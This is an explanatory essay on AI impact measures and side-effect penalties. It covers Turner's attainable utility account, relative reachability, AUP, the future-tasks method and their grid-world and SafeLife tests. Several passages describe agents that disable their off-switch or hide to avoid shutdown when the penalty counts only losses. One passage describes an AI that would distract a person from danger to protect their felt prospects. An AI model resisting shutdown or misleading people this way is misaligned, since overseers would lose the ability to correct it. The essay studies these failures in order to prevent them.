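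Turner gives the example of jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach, an enormous change in the state of the universe that matters to no one. Ricardo Meneghin, a commenter, replies that the change is enormous only in a complete physical description, which no agent uses. He argues that a useful agent ignores the air it displaces, but that its model will describe humans in detail if they are important enough to its plans that it might need to kill them. He concludes that the agent's own model already provides a good impact measure.

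That reply gives up the neutrality that made the approach attractive. XYZ's model, unlike a human's, would describe pebbles in detail. An agent could also model humans closely but only as obstacles. A change that stopped them getting in its way might then look small, even if it ruined their lives.

Yudkowsky considers giving an AI a general measure of distance that works whether the AI thinks in terms of atoms, quarks or chess moves, and remarks that this already sounds far from trivial. It isn't safe to simplify the measure by leaving out whatever people currently ignore. One commenter on Armstrong's post imagines an AI that runs a fan to make an apple fall off a table, and runs it in a way that also steers a hurricane. The commenter argues that people leave the weather to luck because they can't control it, and would care a lot if they could. Armstrong replies that people would still be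 mostly indifferent to a change that kept the weather's general features, such as the same weather arriving six days later.

Defenders of coarse-graining can answer that the variables don't have to be things people care about. Hardly anyone cares about the rotation of Io for its own sake. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that the moon's disappearance would be high-impact mainly because of its effects on everything else. A varied enough list of variables might therefore detect a catastrophe without describing human values.

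This works best for disasters that disrupt nearly everything, which Turner calls objective impact. Apart from Io, all of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples are on Earth. An AI that turned Pebblia's pebbles into obsidian would leave all of them unchanged, so R would be close to 0, and pebblehoarders could reasonably object that the list isn't neutral.

### A bonus and a crisis of worldview

Turner also argues that our sense of impact isn't about the state of the world. He predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who can go about their day but has no idea what anything is made of as it would to someone who knows about atoms.

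Someone might read a physics textbook and conclude that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner went through a crisis like this and remembers being unsure what was a big deal until the crisis ended.

The two cases form a dilemma. If our sense of impact depends on what we think the world is made of, then not knowing about atoms should change how the bonus feels, but apparently it doesn't. If our sense of impact doesn't depend on this, then a crisis about particles shouldn't affect it, but the crisis disrupts it badly. Turner's explanation is that the person in the crisis no longer knows whether anything is worth wanting.

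The argument has a gap, because someone who knows nothing about atoms still knows about money, rent and shops, so a measure based on everyday things would still give the bonus its usual impact. The same measure would fail in the crisis, when the person doubts whether everyday things are real. The evidence also consists only of one person's memory and a prediction about an imagined feeling.

The traffic jam is a better example because the cars on the road are in the same state for the late commuter and for the person at home, but only the commuter is affected. Adding each party's location to the measure would account for this difference, but XYZ and a human standing side by side would still disagree about the impact of the torture on Iniron.

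This still concerns only what people intuitively consider impact, and Turner acknowledges that nobody had claimed state-based theories explain those intuitions. Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher who hosts AXRP, asks why anyone should start from the meaning of "impact" rather than from cases in which an AI might do something undesirable. Turner answers that the intuitions are unusually clear and lead to the behaviour designers want, whereas people who start from test cases tend to mix up different concerns.

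An impact measure can be useful without matching people's intuitions about what matters, just as a smoke alarm detects particles that nobody cares about and still wakes people before the fire reaches them. But fire doesn't adapt to the alarm, while an AI penalized for impact searches for plans that score well on its task and keep the measured changes small. The list of variables therefore has to work even for an agent that may find omissions its designers missed.

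Turner later partly combined the two approaches. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines a distance between states based on how much an agent could achieve from each, across a range of possible goals. This distance still measures a change in the state of the world, but the size of the change depends on the goals.

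## Impact as a change in how well someone can get what they want

Turner's answer to the fifteen-minute exercise is that something is a big deal to someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. Pebbles, cars and stars matter only through what they allow or prevent. In the notation of the shared formula I(e, p), the answer becomes

I(e, p) = AU(p, after e) − AU(p, expected before e)

AU stands for *attainable utility*, which is how well party p can expect to achieve its goals from its current situation if it acts well. The result is positive if the event leaves the party better able to achieve its goals than it expected, and negative if it leaves the party less able.

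The robot in the room with the vase shows why the comparison is with what the party expected, and not simply with what it had a moment ago. At the start, the robot's attainable utility is 0.81. One step later it is 0.9, because the reward is closer. Nothing surprising has happened, so it would be odd to call the step a windfall of 0.09. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity that avoids this mistake, the *temporal-difference error*:

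δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s is the old state and s′ the new one. For the step the robot expected to take, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. If someone parks a trolley across the direct route before the robot sets off, only the four-step detour is left, so the robot's attainable utility falls from 0.81 to 0.66 and the impact is −0.15. Turner identifies the feeling of impact with this kind of error. On this view, people feel an impact when something they learn changes their estimate of how well things will go for them.

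### Which plans count

A person estimates attainable utility by imagining the plans open to them and discarding all but roughly the best. Someone with a free afternoon could relax at home, buy groceries or go hiking, and the afternoon is worth about as much as the best of the three. If that plan falls through, the person therefore loses only the difference in value between it and the next best. Turner describes how losing a plan can seem like a real setback until the person notices an alternative that is nearly as good, and the impact vanishes.

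The last post in the opening part of *Reframing Impact* adds that what a person *could* do doesn't count for much if they know they won't do it. Turner's example is a sad person with three options. They will mope and watch Netflix with probability 0.90 (utility 1), text their ex with probability 0.06 (utility −500), or work with probability 0.04 (utility 10). One reader asked whether it would be a big deal if one of the options disappeared. The answer depends on which estimate we use. The table assumes that the remaining options keep their relative probabilities.

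| | Best plan | Prediction of what they will do |
|---|---|---|
| All three options | 10 | −28.7 |
| Phone lost, so no texting | 10 | 1.4 |
| Office closed, so no work | 1 | −30.3 |

If impact is measured by the best plan available, losing the phone has no impact and the closed office is a loss of 9. If it is measured by what the person is predicted to do, losing the phone is a gain of about 30 and the closed office hardly matters. The second set of results seems closer to how the person would feel, at least if they know themselves well. Turner also thinks the impact people feel is based on a prediction, but treats how they forecast their own behaviour as a black box, because nobody knows how to formalise it.

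In formal work, attainable utility usually means the best-plan figure, called V(s) in reinforcement learning. A program can calculate it exactly in a small world. The numbers in the rest of this section use this definition.

### One rule for every verdict

The next table applies the formula to the earlier thought experiments. The numbers are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Event | Party | Expected | After | Impact |
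|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles turn to obsidian | XYZ at home | 7 | 0 | −7 |
| | Human on Earth | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Torture on Iniron | Human on Earth | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| | XYZ anywhere safe | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Asteroid strikes Earth | Human or XYZ on Earth | 7 | 0 | −7 |
| | XYZ at home | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Traffic jam | Commuter late for an interview | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| | Driver in the open lane | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| News that the sun will not explode | Someone who grew up expecting it to | 1 | 7 | +6 |
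| | Anyone else | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The sun is the case that needs the "expected" term. The state of the sun is the same in the last two rows, and so is the news. Only the starting estimate differs. (In Turner's cartoon, Harry Potter interrupts to object that the sun doesn't have enough mass to go supernova.)

The Iniron example shows that "what someone wants" has to cover more than their own life. The torture takes nothing away from a person on Earth, who may be unable to do anything about it. But that person wants other people not to suffer, and every plan now open to them leads to a world with more suffering than they expected. Their attainable utility is lower, even though their abilities in the ordinary sense are unchanged. "Ability" is therefore slightly misleading here, and "how well things can go by that person's standards" might be closer.

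The formula also handles cases that were awkward for measures of the world's state. Being locked in a room moves few objects but rules out most of a person's plans, so the formula counts it as a large impact. A harder example, also from Turner, is a pill that makes the person who takes it think murder is fine. Life after the pill may go perfectly well by the person's new values, but the impact is terrible by their old ones, because a future murderer is now in charge of their plans. People asked about the pill beforehand presumably judge it by their current values. The formula matches their judgment only if it uses the same goals for p on both sides of the minus sign, which designers would have to specify.

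### The canal

An invented case will help compare measures later. A robot is deciding whether to block a canal. A boat owner carries goods on the canal, and a farmer beside it needs water, which would back up into the fields if the robot blocked the canal. The robot's own goals don't depend on the canal. Everyone expects the robot to do nothing.

| | Robot | Boat owner | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
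| Attainable utility if the robot does nothing | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Attainable utility if it blocks the canal | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Impact of blocking | 0 | −8 | +5 |

One rule gives three different answers for the same event, and all of them are correct.

The account doesn't combine the three numbers into one. Adding them gives −3, but this assumes that a unit of utility means the same for the boat owner as for the farmer. Multiplying all of the farmer's utilities by ten would change the total to +42 without changing any of the farmer's choices. For this example, we can suppose that the scales match.

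Attainable utility also depends on what a party believes. If the boat owner is on holiday and hasn't heard about the blockage, their estimate is still 10, and they feel no impact until somebody tells them and it falls to 2. If they then learned that a new railway could carry the same goods nearly as well, their estimate would rise to perhaps 9, and most of the impact would disappear although the canal was still blocked.

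### The landscape of attainable utilities

Each party in the canal example has one set of goals. Turner also considers the attainable utilities of all kinds of goals together, and calls this the *attainable utility landscape*. Settlers looking for a place to live ask whether the soil is fertile, the water is fit to drink and the hills contain anything worth trading. Each question is about how well someone there could achieve a particular goal. Ore that the settlers' tools can't reach doesn't improve their trading prospects until they get better tools. Cultivating the soil improves their farming prospects, but fouling the river in the process makes clean water harder to get.

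If the sea submerges a forest, deer become much less likely to survive there and fish become more likely to. XYZ and a human disagree about pebbles because they have different goals, and the commuter and the driver in the open lane are affected differently because of where they are. The deer and the fish both want to stay alive in the same place, but the flood affects them differently because only the fish can breathe underwater.

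The landscape makes the distinction between value impact and objective impact easier to state. The torture on Iniron lowers attainable utility for goals like human ones but not for most others. The asteroid lowers it for nearly every goal that anyone on Earth might have. Turner suggests that when people affect each other objectively, they usually do so by changing each other's *power*, the ability to achieve many different goals. Many impacts are of both kinds. A pandemic that confines someone to their home has objective impact because it interferes with almost anything they might want to do, and it also has some value impact if they miss their family. The gift voucher that works in only one chain of shops no longer has to be classified as one kind or the other, because we can say that it raises attainable utility for some goals and not others.

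If a person were dropped on the moon without equipment, their ability to achieve almost any goal would be close to zero. They couldn't even achieve the goal of living on the moon, and dying quickly would be about the only goal still easy to achieve. Earth is unusual because it allows a very wide range of goals to be achieved.

#### What the landscape has in common with the environment

Turner proved that in finite deterministic Markov decision processes, the landscape contains the same information as the environment's structure. These are simple worlds with a limited number of states, where each action leads to one certain next state. The structure consists of which states lead to which, plus the discount factor, and doesn't include a reward function. Anyone who knows the structure can calculate the best attainable value for every possible goal, and Turner showed that anyone who knows those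 values can also work out the structure.

For example, a traveller at a fork must go to either a harbour or a mill, and can never leave after arriving. Each of the three places is taken in turn as the goal, and the traveller gets a reward of 1 for every time step spent at the goal, with γ = 0.9. The table lists the highest discounted reward available from each place for each goal.

| Goal | From the fork | From the harbour | From the mill |
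|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the fork | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be at the harbour | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Be at the mill | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Someone with only these nine numbers could redraw the map. From the harbour, the values for the fork and the mill are both 0, so a traveller at the harbour must stay there for good. Staying for good is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and this is 10 in the table, so γ is 0.9. The 9 in the harbour row is 0.9 × 10, which means the harbour is one step from the fork. The same reasoning applies to the mill. The 1 in the top row shows that a traveller who starts at the fork is there for only one step and can't come back.

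In general, the values for as many suitable goals like these as there are states are enough for the reconstruction. We can't recover the names of the states or actions, or whether two actions have exactly the same results. This partly satisfies the old *representation-agnostic* property, because renaming states and actions doesn't change what anyone can achieve.

The theorem applies to small, fully known worlds and perfect planners, and it doesn't show that attainable utility is the right thing to measure. If anything, it makes Turner's account less distinct from its rivals, because a complete description of what agents could achieve in an environment is as informative as a complete description of the environment's structure. Turner presents the landscape as a change of emphasis. The complete landscape also includes goals that nobody has, such as keeping some unreachable stars in a certain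 pattern, so anyone using it to measure impact still has to choose which goals to count and how much weight to give each.

A related theorem concerns *opportunity cost*, which arises when an action makes one goal easier to achieve and another harder. Turner shows that it exists in exactly those environments where some state offers more than one possible future. When the traveller sets off for the harbour, the value of the harbour goal rises from 9 to 10 and the value of the mill goal drops from 9 to 0. One reader asked whether a world where every place connects directly to every other would avoid opportunity cost. Turner replied that it wouldn't, because going to one place next still means not going to another. An agent whose choices make any difference therefore can't avoid changing how achievable some goals are, and penalties built from attainable utility, such as the one Naiff and Goel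 describe, have to add up the changes over a chosen set of goals.

### Is it a tautology?

A reader of the series said the central claim seemed true by definition. Turner agreed that it is a tautology, but replied that the early posts were meant to point out something almost nobody writing about impact had said, which is that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. Under the usual definition, breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it, whereas Turner would call it a side effect because the vase's owner can't easily repair it.

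Daniel Filan makes a similar observation in an interview with Turner on AXRP (2021). He says that when a robot breaks a vase, the problem seems to be that the owner can no longer put it on the table, and has little to do with what the robot can no longer do.

This tautology was still useful because it directed attention to the right place. But it can't be wrong, so the thought experiments don't confirm it. They can only test the more specific claim that how big a deal something seems to people depends on their estimate of how well they can get what they want. Even this claim is untestable if "what they want" includes avoiding anything that turns out to bother them.

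Turner illustrated the danger well in the AXRP interview, while arguing that people are not well described as maximising an objective. In a trivial sense they always are, because humanity perfectly maximises an objective that equals 1 if the history of the universe turns out exactly as it did, and 0 otherwise. But people with that objective would always get exactly what they wanted, so no event could have an impact on them. The account is empty unless someone describes people's goals before looking at their reactions.

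The word "want" has more than one meaning. When a reader asked about this, Turner cited a University of Michigan experiment that found separate brain circuits for wanting and liking in rats. Rats with the liking circuit disabled ate as much as ever but gave no sign of enjoying it. Rats with the wanting circuit disabled seemed to enjoy food just as much but didn't look for it. Turner imagined losing each system. Losing the liking system would be terrible but not the worst thing possible, since Turner cares about more than enjoyment. Losing the wanting system would be like losing much of one's ability to plan and act, and good things would happen mostly by luck.

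The prediction version of attainable utility explains that second verdict well, because a person who won't pursue any of the available plans can expect little from them. The best-plan version has trouble explaining it, because all the plans are still available. Turner hadn't considered the different senses of "want" at length, and doubted that the series needed to choose one.

### Impact without gain or loss

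One reader described a taxi driver who doesn't mind where the next customer wants to go. When the customer gives an address, the driver's plans for the next half hour change considerably, which the reader considered a clear example of impact. Turner's formula gives an impact of 0, since no address is better or worse for the driver than another. Turner accepted that one can reasonably study how far plans change, but said that hearing the address just feels like learning something.

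The objection is stronger when the change is bigger. Suppose someone has to move to a distant city where life will be exactly as good as it is now, but with different friends and work. Most people would call this a very big deal. Turner could answer that real moves involve losses, such as leaving old friends behind, and that these losses explain the feeling. That may be true of most moves, but the feeling might not disappear even if the gains fully offset the losses. The same reader would have accepted "how we can get what we want" but objected to "how *well*", because the extra word reduces a change of life to a single number.

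Another reader tried to find a counterexample to the account. In it, you believe that a planet is home to aliens, some happy and some in terrible pain, in proportions that cancel out exactly by your own moral standards. You then learn that something vaporised the planet long ago. You could never have helped, the news changes none of your plans, and by your standards the universe is neither better nor worse. The reader still found this impactful, but suggested that the feeling is a rough proxy for effects on our values and our ability to achieve them, and that contrived cases can trigger it by mistake. Turner didn't have this feeling when imagining the case, and experienced the news as just another fact.

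Argument can't settle this, because each is reporting a reaction to something imaginary. The reader's explanation is fairly compatible with Turner's account, though. If the feeling is a proxy, it could still be a proxy for attainable utility, much as hunger is an imperfect proxy for the need for food.

The same reader also asked whether impact might be *value of information*, which is how much better someone can choose because they know something. This definition handles the planet example no better, since the news about the planet is useless. It also fits the main examples poorly. The taxi driver needs the address to do the job at all, so the address has high value, but Turner, at least, doesn't find it a big deal. If nobody can escape or deflect the asteroid, hearing about it may not improve anyone's decisions, yet few people would be indifferent to the news.

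The formula also works for agents that consider all outcomes equally good. Their attainable utility never changes, so every event scores 0, which is correct because they have no preference about what happens.

### What twenty readers can show

Turner asked friends strange questions to check their intuitions, and reported that the examples had worked for the twenty or so people who tried the first part of the series. This makes it unlikely that the intuitions are peculiar to Turner, but it is much weaker evidence about people in general. If 14 per cent of the population disagreed, twenty people chosen at random would still all agree about one time in twenty. Turner also didn't choose the readers at random or publish their answers, and the material they were reading led towards a particular conclusion.

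The public comments contain some dissent. In one exercise, readers imagine that they live in a maze, want only to reach a grey tile, and get stuck. One reader replied that being stuck didn't feel particularly bad. Turner answered that it feels like a setback only to someone who understands the maze well enough to see what they have lost, and later admitted leaving out the rule that the tile was reachable at the start. The reader's reaction fits the formula, because a person who never expected to reach the tile loses nothing. But the same reader was also unmoved by the exploding sun, reasoning that life would go on as usual until the last moment. The reader compared people who hear that the sun will survive after all to a doomsday cult on the morning after the predicted date, and thought they would be more puzzled than relieved.

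A survey could find out how common such reactions are by asking people to rate events for which attainable utility and a change of plans give different answers, such as the taxi address and the equally good new city. Turner was trying to find an impact measure, and said that discovering a human universal along the way would be a bonus.

Even a perfect description of felt impact might make a poor objective for an AI. A driver heading for a cliff feels no impact until they notice the cliff. Turner points out that an AI told to protect the driver's estimate of their own prospects would have a reason to distract them from the cliff. He accepts that the formulas aren't yet good enough to serve as an explicit objective.

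## Measuring impact from the agent's own viewpoint

The robot beside the canal can predict how a blockage would affect its own prospects far more easily than how it would affect the boat owner's. It can judge its own prospects with only a model of how the world responds to its actions, which it needs for its task anyway. Judging the boat owner's prospects requires knowing what boat owners want, can do and believe. If the robot's own prospects were a good enough gauge of impact, designers wouldn't have to describe anyone's values, and a human engineer and a Pebblehoarder could install the same formula.

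Measuring impact from the agent's own viewpoint might work because some impact is objective. Events like the asteroid ruin robots' plans as well as people's. But the robot's actual goal is too narrow to measure impact by, because blocking the canal leaves its attainable utility at 5. Researchers therefore add *auxiliary goals*, which nobody has asked the agent to pursue, and measure how well the agent could achieve them. For example, a robot that blocks the canal can no longer float a crate down it, even if it never had a crate to move.

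Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, explain why designers should care about such abilities. Designers rarely get a reward function right the first time, so they watch what the agent does and correct the function. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment, so the agent should stay able to pursue the correct goal even before anyone has written it down. Broken equipment hinders every goal that uses it, probably including the correct one. An agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the correct one.

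The argument depends on an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rising and falling together. If its ability to achieve a random goal is only weakly related to its ability to achieve the correct one, protecting the first does little to protect the second.

### Why reversibility is too blunt

The simplest measure of this kind has a single auxiliary goal, which is to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

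R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any course of action achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The reversibility penalty is then 1 − R(current state; baseline state).

This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette therefore receives the full penalty for the first egg, and breaking vases afterwards doesn't increase it.

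*Relative reachability* replaces the single goal with one goal for every possible state. The agent works out how easily it could reach each state from the baseline and how easily it can reach the same state now. It subtracts the second number from the first, counts the result as 0 if the state has become easier to reach, and averages over all the states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

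|S| is the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the sum with a room that contains two vases and an agent that can break them but not mend them. The table extends their example to the case where both vases break. It ignores delay (γ = 1), so each state is either reachable or not.

| State to reach | Both vases whole (baseline) | After breaking the first | After breaking both |
|---|---|---|---|
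| Both whole | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Relative reachability penalty** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **Reversibility penalty** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from two, but each additional broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2^k, however many there are in the room. In a room with a hundred vases, the first adds 0.5 and the other ninety-nine together add slightly less than that. The penalty for breaking ten is almost the same as for breaking all hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value more, and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help with the vases, but the measure would then need information about what people value.

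Because the formula compares states one by one, an agent can't make up for a loss with an unrelated gain. Suppose it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, destroys it and puts a vase there instead. The agent may be able to reach as many states as before, so a measure that only counted reachable states would show no change. Relative reachability still penalizes the agent for losing access to every state that included the sushi.

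### Attainable utility preservation

Many goals aren't about reaching one exact state. Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), accepts any reward function as an auxiliary goal. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns Q-values, and the penalty compares the Q-value of acting with that of doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

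R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight. The division by SCALE is there because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. If a designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, PENALTY and SCALE would both grow tenfold and the result would stay the same. (The auxiliary rewards have to be positive for this version of SCALE to make sense.)

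Here is an invented case with three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of doing nothing | Q-value of acting | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 (a loss) |
| C | 10 | 12 | 2 (a gain) |
| Total | 20 | | 5 |

The scaled penalty is 5/20 = 0.25. Suppose the action earns a task reward of 1 and doing nothing earns 0. At a weight of 2, acting scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent acts. At a weight of 5, acting scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the agent does nothing. Its choice changes at a weight of 4, where both options score 0.

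If the measure counted only losses, the total would be 3 instead of 5 and the scaled penalty would be 0.15. The agent would still act at a weight of 5, with a score of 0.25.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable, even though designers would be glad if it got better at the correct goal, because designers also have to be able to switch it off. Suppose they are about to do so. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be off and unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. If it hides in the factory, it keeps all its abilities. Hiding loses nothing compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone is 0. The absolute version penalizes the agent for everything it would have lost by accepting shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues agree that this helps, but note that it also discourages improvements people would welcome.

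### One family of measures

Relative reachability and AUP look different on the page, but Krakovna and colleagues show that both fit one formula:

d = Σ w_x f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(now))

Here x runs over a list of things the agent might want, V_x is how well the agent could get x, w_x is a weight, and f determines which changes count. For relative reachability, the list contains every state and f keeps only losses. For AUP, the list contains the reward functions the designer supplies and f takes the absolute value. The list and f can be chosen independently, so a designer could also build a version of relative reachability that counts gains, or a version of AUP that leaves them out. If AUP's list has one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for getting there, AUP differs from relative reachability only in the choice of f.

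The *future-tasks* method reaches nearly the same place from a different starting point. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If the robot breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. So the agent gets a bonus for how well it could do an unknown second task, starting from wherever the first one leaves things:

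bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely as the next goal. V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps from s to task i's goal. β is the weight on the future. D is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before then, because discounting treats each step as having a 1 − γ chance of being the last.

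One flaw in this version is that it can give the agent a reason to take food from a person who is about to eat it, because eating the food would make any later task involving it impossible. To prevent this, the agent is compared with a hypothetical second agent that follows a default course, such as doing nothing, and then attempts the same future task. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only once both agents have completed it. The second agent can't complete a task that needs the eaten food, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food.

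With this change, and in a world without randomness, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the default agent would be three steps from some goal, while the real agent is five steps away. The bonus for that goal is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because it depends on whichever agent is farther away. The relative reachability penalty is 0.9³ − 0.9⁵, or about 0.14. If the real agent were only two steps away, the bonus would be 0.73 and the penalty would be 0. The two add up to 0.73 whatever the real agent does, so raising the bonus lowers the penalty by the same amount.

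The new method's main contribution is therefore to justify relative reachability, which began as an intuitive formula that worked in small tests. The 2020 paper derives the formula's incentives from a simple assumption about later jobs. It also replaces the question "what is a side effect?" with "what might we want done next?", which is easier to think about. The uniform list of future goals is still hard to defend as a description of what anyone will ask for.

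### Tests in small grid worlds

The early experiments all used toy worlds, most of them with a few dozen states, and their authors present them as proofs of concept.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 comparison used a grid with a box in the agent's way. The shortest path to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent can then push the box back but ends up on the wrong side of it, so neither path lets the agent restore the exact starting state. In 20 runs with different random seeds, the agent with a reversibility penalty always pushed the box into the corner, as did the agent with no penalty. Agents with relative reachability or AUP nearly always took the longer path.

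For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. This is a fair way to compare the measures at their best, but designers outside the laboratory wouldn't have that score to help them choose a weight.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small worlds, each with one tempting side effect. In most of them, the agent got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and the experimenters subtracted 2 from a hidden score if it caused the side effect. For each trial, they generated 30 auxiliary goals by assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The table shows which agents avoided the side effects, except for two variants that differ only in their baseline.

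| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling its off-switch | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Stopping a pallet that was none of its business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| AUP, comparing one step ahead | Avoided | Avoided | Caused | Avoided | Avoided |
| AUP, counting losses only | Avoided | Avoided | Caused | Avoided | Avoided |
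| Relative reachability | Avoided | Avoided | Caused | Caused | Avoided |
| No penalty | Caused | Caused | Caused | Avoided | Avoided |

AUP performs better than relative reachability, but mostly for reasons other than its use of goals instead of states. Relative reachability disabled the off-switch because it counts only losses, and AUP did the same when Turner and colleagues made it count only losses. The off-switch test in the current version of the 2018 paper gave similar results. When the researchers compared outcomes with those of an agent that never acted, both measures failed if they counted only losses and passed if they also counted gains. The vase result comes from the choice of baseline, which a later section covers. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses their design choices.

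The one-step version of AUP failed on the off-switch because the agent could disable the switch a step later. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step to disable it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is about 250.

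In the crate world, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate. If abilities were unrelated, Turner and colleagues reason, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't wedge the crate". The result supports the claim that abilities rise and fall together, at least on a small grid. A random goal there gives some reward to every state, so any action that puts many states out of reach will make almost all such goals harder to achieve. In a factory or an office, an agent has far more ways to do harm while leaving most of its own options intact.

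The tests also showed an upper limit on the weight λ. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished. In the crate world, side effects appeared when λ was too small.

The future-tasks method did well in its own tests in 2020, which included puzzles where the agent collects coins and can push boxes into places where they get permanently stuck. In the puzzle with two boxes, agents with no penalty and agents rewarded for reversibility both caused two side effects per episode. The future-tasks agent caused none when it calculated its bonus exactly. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. When a small neural network estimated the bonus instead, the agent averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three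 for an agent with no bonus. The approximation also made the agent less reliable in the easier worlds. For example, it broke the vase in about 12 per cent of episodes, while the exact version never did.

### One meaningless goal in SafeLife

Relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states, which makes memory a serious obstacle. A world with a thousand states has a million pairs, and SafeLife has billions of states. When Wainwright and Eckersley released SafeLife in 2019, they wrote that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

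AUP has an advantage here, because it needs one Q-function per auxiliary goal and the designer decides how many goals to use. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used one. The agent first took 100,000 random steps in SafeLife. The researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. This one compressed each view of the game to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what the number should represent. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then 3.9 million steps learning the real task with a penalty for changing that ability. The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. With only one goal, the researchers left out the SCALE term.

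They compared this agent with one trained by the same algorithm but without a penalty. They defined side effects as damage to the fragile green patterns and measured it with the same distance as Wainwright and Eckersley.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns, more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower |
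| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns near random spawners | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell protected green cells better in some of the levels where nothing moved by itself, but it earned less reward. Near the spawners, it usually left the agent wandering and earning nothing. AUP gives only a small penalty for a change the agent can easily undo, such as moving a crate, which probably explains much of the difference.

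Turner and colleagues suspect that even one meaningless goal works because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so the damage will affect almost any single goal. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, although a larger sample ought to be better. This was the reverse of what happened in the small grid worlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also wondered whether the penalty happened to guide the agent towards good strategies. That could explain the higher reward, but not by itself the undamaged patterns.

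The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. In a separate test on the easy building task, the researchers generated a new level for every episode, and the penalised agents still caused less damage than the unpenalised one. Raising the penalty's weight made the agents more cautious until they stopped moving.

### From Q-values to outside scores

Companies now mostly build agents from language models, and it isn't clear how such an agent would calculate its best possible performance on a list of auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of AUP's penalty and replace the Q-values with scores from separate overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that returns a number. For each action a that the main agent proposes, the penalty is

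Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a designated safe action, such as deferring to a person. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the main agent's own estimate of how useful the action is.

Their second change is to the weight. AUP's designer has to guess λ in advance. Overman and Bayati's system adjusts it after every decision:

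new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss runs from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for a bad one, α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015.

They prove that the average loss over the first T decisions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

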